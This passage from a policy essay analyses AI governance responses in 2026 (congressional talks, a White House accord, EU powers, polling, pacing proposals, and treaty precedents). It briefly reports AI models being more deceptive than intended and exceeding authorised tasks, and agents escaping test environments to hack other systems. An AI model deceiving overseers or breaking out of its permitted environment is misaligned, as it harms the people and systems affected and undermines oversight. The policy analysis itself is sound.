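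Two days later, senators from both parties seemed close to a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that they might introduce it within a week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one version that would let the commerce secretary make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a requirement lawyers call a duty of care.

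The senators were arguing again by 11 September, mainly over how far the bill should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

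By 16 September, Congress had almost no chance of passing anything before November's elections. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year. On the 29th, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working on the bill with him, said the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the elections. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) quotes Cruz as frustrated by this.

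The talks lost their momentum and came to a standstill within nineteen days, but the public had not lost interest. Newspapers were still covering AI heavily at the end of September. In Downs's issue-attention cycle, people lose interest when they see how much they would have to give up for a solution. In this case, the most powerful politicians in the country had opposed a solution from the start.

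Kingdon's model fits better. People recognised the problem, and Congress had many proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted to block state laws on AI development for three years and to have large developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Kennedy also wanted a kill switch, but under the companies' control.

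None of the bills had enough support to pass. Having several may have made agreement harder, because legislators worried about AI could each support a different one. Supporters of any bill would also have had to get past Johnson, who controlled the House timetable, and a president who could veto it. The thalidomide amendments offer them some encouragement, since President Kennedy changed sides on Kefauver's bill within weeks. But Kennedy was facing reports of thousands of children with birth defects, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion had hurt a company.

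### The White House accord

Trump invited the heads of the main AI companies to lunch on 29 September, the day Cruz and Klobuchar reported their standstill. That afternoon, the White House released a set of promises that he and the executives had signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though it states that some of the steps might later become law.

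When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Earlier in the day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a stricter alternative that would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Warner used a procedure that a single senator can block, and Cruz did so. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that federal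 standards also had to deal with the growing number of state laws.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who supported Warner, doubted that companies heading for some of the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their shareholders. Schatz also said that the Senate should come back from its break if an AI catastrophe happened before the elections, which implies that he did not think anything so far had been bad enough to make the Senate act.

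A voluntary agreement can be useful. American nuclear companies set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and it has lasted more than four decades. AI companies have a similar reason to watch each other, since one company's accident could lead to rules for all of them. But the nuclear companies also answered to a government regulator that could close their plants, and the accord created no such regulator for AI.

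The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the 31st. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These commitments are more specific than many voluntary promises. Anyone will be able to check in January whether the companies have kept their promise to the president to hire auditors, though breaking it would not be illegal.

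### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also held back a model, at least for a while. In August it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after internal safety tests in which the model was more deceptive than the company wanted and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The news came a day before the White House lunch (The News International, *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify*, 2026).

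OpenAI's delay is the best example of a company holding back in 2026, because no law required it and competitors could gain from it. The intrusion probably contributed, since OpenAI had tightened its requirements in response, though the company gave Astra's abilities as a separate reason.

But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the reports. The company had held back one version until it had a better one, much as a car maker might delay a model with bad brakes. The delay lasted only about three months and may have served OpenAI's commercial interests, since customers have little use for an AI system that ignores the limits of its task. This makes it hard to see the decision as evidence of a norm of restraint.

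### The midterms and the European Union

Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that, before the congressional elections of 3 November, AI executives were preparing for a Democratic majority. Lieu had privately suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. The new members do not take their seats until January 2027, so the elections could not have changed any law by early December, whoever won. The old Congress remains in session until January, and Cruz had said that his committee could consider the Senate bill in this post-election session at the earliest.

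The European Commission has more power to act. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other systems.

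European governments had agreed in 2024 on those powers and when they would begin. The Commission could therefore respond to the intrusion without waiting for a new law, as the FDA could when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. However, *The Next Web* reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption exempts internal tests. If they are right, the law covers accidents with products that companies sell but does not cover this one, which happened in a laboratory.

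### What the polls show

Americans turned against data centres, the buildings where AI companies run their computers, before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that three separate polling efforts dated the change to February and March 2026. Until then, the public had been split roughly evenly between support, opposition and no opinion. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Two other polls found that at least 71% opposed having one built near them.

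These polls are weak evidence about the intrusion, because much of the opposition has little to do with dangerous models. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. People can oppose a data center because it is noisy and raises their bills without having any view on whether AI will escape human control.

Worry about AI itself is older still. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey from the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly. With support already so high, no incident could have raised it much. The intrusion might have made people care more about an opinion they already held, but that would affect how they vote or what they ask candidates, and would hardly change their answers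 when a survey asks whether they want rules.

None of the polls that Lichtenberg collects can properly measure the intrusion's effect, because none asked the same people the same question about AI safety in both June and August. They do suggest that public opinion was not what stopped Congress in September.

### How much the intrusion caused

Some of the year's most important decisions came before the intrusion, so it cannot have caused them. In early June Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. That same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted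 the controls about two weeks later.

This was probably the strictest action the American government took against a frontier AI company all year, and it followed another company's discovery, not a disaster or even an accident. The government also gave little public explanation. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the testing framework under the June order. Companies and governments can hardly adopt a norm if they are not allowed to read the rule.

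Local opposition to data centres also held back AI companies before July. In the first three months of 2026, it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. None of the bills introduced after the intrusion has cost the industry nearly as much.

The effects of the intrusion are hardest to separate from those of Coxon's resignation. The Senate talks gained momentum 51 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, but only two days after Coxon's post. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also dates several new efforts by the two parties to the week after Coxon and other insiders spoke out. The resignation therefore seems to be the more immediate cause.

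But people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, and far fewer noticed. Jan Leike's announcement on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in two days. Coxon's had more than 100 million. The intrusion may be part of the reason, since METR's report had appeared only thirteen days earlier and gave readers a real example of what Coxon was warning about. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed a letter about slowing down.

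Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is that people often believe a claim because they keep seeing others repeat it. Economists and legal scholars call this an availability cascade, and it can start with something as trivial as which accounts happen to share a post first. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If this happened in September, the reaction looked like a response to evidence but was partly luck, and the next incident might be worse yet get less attention.

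There is also direct evidence that the intrusion mattered to legislators. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They were asking for a vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025, ten months before the intrusion gave them a better argument for it.

### Which changes bind anyone

| Change | Date in 2026 | Does it bind anyone? | Connection to the intrusion |
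|---|---|---|---|
| House kill-switch bill | 23 July | No, it had not become law by the elections | Direct |
| Alabama's subpoena | Late August | Yes, OpenAI must respond | Direct |
| OpenAI's new safeguards | From July | No, OpenAI can change them | Direct |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | August to November | No, and a successor is on sale | Partial |
| White House accord | 29 September | No, it is voluntary | One of several causes |
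| Auditors for six companies | Due 31 December | No, it depends on the accord | One of several causes |
| European Commission's powers | 2 August | Yes, with fines | None, though the reported investigations concern such incidents |

Officials took the two binding measures under powers they already had. Alabama's attorney general could demand evidence under existing state law, and the Commission was using a 2024 act. California had also required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents since January, under a 2025 law. The intrusion gave officials a reason to use such powers, but by the elections it had not led Congress to create any new ones.

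Five months is too short to judge whether more changes will follow. President Roosevelt signed the drug law of 1938 about eight months after the elixir deaths, even though Congress had already been working on a bill for years. Five months is also much too short to show whether the changes will last, because the public is still paying attention to AI. By 2030, OpenAI's safeguards might be gone, or every laboratory might have copied them.

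Even if every measure in the table lasted for decades, companies could keep building more powerful models. They would have to test those models in better isolation, hire auditors and perhaps install a switch. No government or company has responded to the intrusion by naming a kind of model that nobody should build.

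## Whether rivals would keep a rule on AI

Companies and governments tend to keep a rule only while they believe their rivals are keeping it, so they all need to know what counts as breaking it. People who want to restrain AI have proposed forbidding several acts, some of which would be much easier to define and detect than others.

### What the rule would forbid

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies could keep a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, because it was the one limit both sides were likely to think of. Many looser rules were possible, such as using gas only on soldiers or only in defence. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and any attack could have started an argument about whether it broke the rule.

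Schelling thought "no nuclear weapons" had the same advantage. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large load of ordinary ones, but everybody would notice the first one. If two countries had agreed to use at most forty small nuclear bombs each, using a forty-first would have seemed like a minor breach.

A limit set at one point on a scale is easy to erode. Suppose AI companies agreed that people must do at least 20% of the work in AI research. A company at 19% would be behaving hardly any worse than one at 21%, so its rivals would look petty if they treated the breach as a crisis. If they let it pass, several of them might be at 15% a year later.

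Automated AI research without oversight is hard to forbid for this reason. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but the company's research didn't become automated on any particular day. Oversight is also a matter of degree, since a manager can read every change a model makes or skim a weekly summary. Rivals can't see which, because the review happens inside the company.

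Some campaigners also want to ban superintelligence. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a halt to its development until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Developers find out what a model can do mainly by training and testing it, so a company could break such a ban by accident, or break it deliberately and say it had expected a weaker system.

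Governments could instead limit the computing power used to train a model. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips. But governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient. If researchers cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, after two years a company could build the same model with a ninth of the original amount.

Weapons that choose their own targets are easier to define. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes them as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without a person authorising each attack. But a software update might let a drone that needed a person's approval attack without it, and the drone's wreckage might not show which version was running.

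Diplomats also disagree about how much control a person must have over a weapon. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports that one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow "meaningful human control". A soldier who has two seconds to approve each of a hundred targets arguably lacks such control.

| Possible rule | Is a breach easy to define? | Could rivals see one? |
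|---|---|---|
| No nuclear attacks | Yes | Yes, almost at once |
| No automated AI research without oversight | No, companies can automate a little more each month | Only with someone inside the company |
| No superintelligence | Not until somebody has built it | Partly, by watching large data centres |
| No weapons that choose their own targets | Fairly easy, apart from disputes about human control | Rarely, because the difference is in the software |

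None of the AI rules does as well as the nuclear one. Turning a limit of degree into a yes-or-no question might help. For example, a rule could forbid companies from using a new frontier model for AI research until outside examiners had approved it in writing. People would still argue about what the examiners should require, but a company would either have the approval or not.

### Fear and penalties: an illustration

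A clear rule still needs something to make companies keep it after the fear of disaster has gone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would gain 10 by breaking the rule and lose 100 in a disaster. It will keep the rule as long as it thinks breaking it carries more than a 10% chance of disaster.

In normal times the company puts the chance at 2%, so it breaks the rule. A frightening accident raises its estimate to 15%, but the extra 13 points halve every year as people forget. After *t* years, the estimate is 2 + 13 × (½)^*t* per cent. It falls to 10% after a little over eight months, and from then on fear alone does not deter the company.

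Suppose a government uses those eight months to enact a penalty of 9. Even after the company's estimate has fallen back to 2%, breaking the rule has an expected loss of 11 (2 from a disaster and 9 from the penalty), which is still more than the gain of 10.

| Time since the scare | Estimated chance of disaster | Expected cost of breaking the rule, without penalty | With a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
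| At once | 15% | 15 | 24 |
| 1 year | 8.5% | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 years | 5.3% | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| 5 years | 2.4% | 2.4 | 11.4 |
| Long run | 2% | 2 | 11 |

So a fear that lasts eight months could lead to decades of restraint, as it did with the American drug law of 1938.

The example assumes that the government always catches the company. If the company thought it would be caught only half the time, the expected penalty would be only 4.5 and would stop deterring it after about 23 months. A penalty of 9 would deter the company permanently only if the chance of getting caught were above 89%. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to 44%, which is one reason to make penalties large when breaches are hard to detect.

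It also leaves out what rivals do. If a competitor broke the rule and began taking customers, the company's gain from breaking it too might rise from 10 to 15, and an expected cost of 11 would no longer be enough to deter the company. Holding back would also not protect the company from a disaster its competitor caused, as in Tan's model.

Finally, the government might repeal the penalty. The company would have good reason to lobby for repeal, and would be most likely to succeed once voters had stopped worrying. A norm would help because legislators who thought the act was wrong would be less willing to legalize it, and some companies would hold back without weighing the penalty against the gain.

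So far, no American penalty of this kind exists for frontier AI, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's version, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement alone would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to do AI research.

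### Asking companies to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to stop, and they wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By 4 August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman who backed the letter.

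The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky criticized them, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

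Sinofsky had a point, because companies sometimes stop by themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face intrusion. But if one company stopped alone for years, its rivals would overtake it, as Russell's executives fear, and the rivals' models would be no safer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies wanted a neutral body to check that everyone was slowing down at the same time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" and only want the ability to have one later.

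The objection is stronger against the companies' inaction on the tools, because they don't need any government's permission to work out how they would check on each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

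On 3 September, five state legislators, including the lead sponsors of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, asked the companies to do roughly that. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate among themselves and outsiders could verify. The legislators did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office, says that the companies would pace development until safety research catches up.

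This is a good answer to "they could just stop", since it would have the companies slow down together. But the legislators did not say how to tell when safety research had caught up, so the companies could argue about it indefinitely. The agreement might also be illegal, because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. This is probably why Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

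In that essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not other companies did. That step is probably the most useful for holding rivals to a rule, because research happens out of sight.

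On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, but called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic adopted a weaker version itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

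The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the company's plan would slow development far too little. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared the plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he decided that 85 was a more accurate figure than 50. The arithmetic supports him. If six more generations of models separated today's systems from extremely dangerous ones, waiting 14 days at each generation would add twelve weeks, and waiting 90 days would add about a year and a half. Even these figures probably overstate the delay, because the company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

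The fourteen-day limit is a matter of degree, so a competitor could adopt ten days and claim to be just as responsible. Still, an evaluator inside the company could check when training ended and when the research began. Anthropic's promise could become stricter over time, as the Montreal Protocol did, but no competitor is bound to match it.

### Whether China would wait

When the July letter appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" President Trump refused to slow down for much the same reason. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, also thought competing incentives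 could make a slowdown unlikely.

A country with a lead in AI can pause briefly without falling behind. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could wait six months and still be in front. But a norm of restraint has to last for decades, and no lead is that long, so the answer to Catalini's question depends on the Chinese government.

China's first official response to Amodei's essay was hostile. On 14 September, two days after the essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for open and inclusive development of AI. Amodei had invited China to cooperate, but he had also written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, which did not suit the invitation.

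Chinese statements in November were more encouraging. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post surveying Chinese views, reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Trump met President Xi Jinping a few days later and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

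None of this commits China to hold back. The Chinese record of the meeting gives little detail, and *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what the signatories of the July letter worried about. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but like the notification treaty after Chernobyl, it would not limit what either country could build.

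On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of a bright line and urged countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The guardrails are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check on them, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

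Burnham's principle is easy to agree with, because hardly any government wants to lose control of AI and no company would admit that it had. But the principle does not specify which acts would violate it. The demand for independent checks comes closest to doing so, since a developer either gives experts access or does not. Rivals are more likely to keep a promise of that kind than one they can each interpret for themselves.

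### Blinding lasers and landmines

Governments have sometimes agreed to give up a weapon before it did much harm. In October 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering. The United States and China had both developed lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against blinding lasers for several years. No army had yet blinded large numbers of people with them, so campaigners had to persuade governments without a disaster.

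More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and blinding lasers have not become ordinary weapons. The ban has lasted more than thirty years, whereas armies broke the Hague declaration on gas after sixteen.

The rule against blinding lasers has probably lasted because armies gave up so little. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and they have many other ways to disable a soldier. The rule is somewhat unclear, since a laser meant to dazzle someone at a distance can do permanent damage close up, but such a rule can evidently hold if few of those it binds want to break it. Companies want much more from automated AI research than armies wanted from blinding lasers.

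The treaty banning antipersonnel landmines drew a clearer line but has done worse. It spread quickly at first, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this.

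All five countries that left the treaty border Russia, which never joined and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. They had kept the rule for years anyway, but once they began to fear an invasion, they saw mines as more valuable and their own restraint as one-sided.

The norm has not disappeared, but it failed where it was under most pressure, in the countries with the strongest reason to want mines. Those governments gave the six months' notice the treaty requires instead of secretly breaking it, and they promised to keep protecting civilians. Most other members have stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia, though its border is short and remote.

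An AI agreement could fail in the same way if one major developer stayed out. Six months' notice might also help less than it does with mines, because a company could train and use a powerful new model in that time.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have debated weapons that choose their own targets for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2025, 156 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), the resolution told the CCW's members to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the draft by August 2026. The expert group working on it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

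CCW members met in Geneva that November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. More than 100 countries wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But all 128 members had to agree, and Russia objected. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a *Guardian* report, says the talks collapsed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after an all-night session.

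The conference instead told countries to draft, "by consensus", an instrument that might not be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy (Foulkes, 2026, *Killer robots*).

Most American voters supported a treaty banning these weapons, but their government opposed a ban, so voters are not the main obstacle. In a 2025 survey, 74% wanted the United States to work for such a treaty, with an international agency to enforce it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts support at 81% a year earlier. Respondents had read arguments on both sides, and at least 60% found each argument against a treaty convincing, including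 that restraint could give enemies the upper hand.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one without Russia. Campaigners did this with landmines in 1996, when talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only partial limits. Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to Ottawa, and they signed a treaty fourteen months later. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatise the weapons and make it harder for its members to buy them. But Finland and Poland would still face the threat from Russia that led them to decide to leave the landmine treaty.
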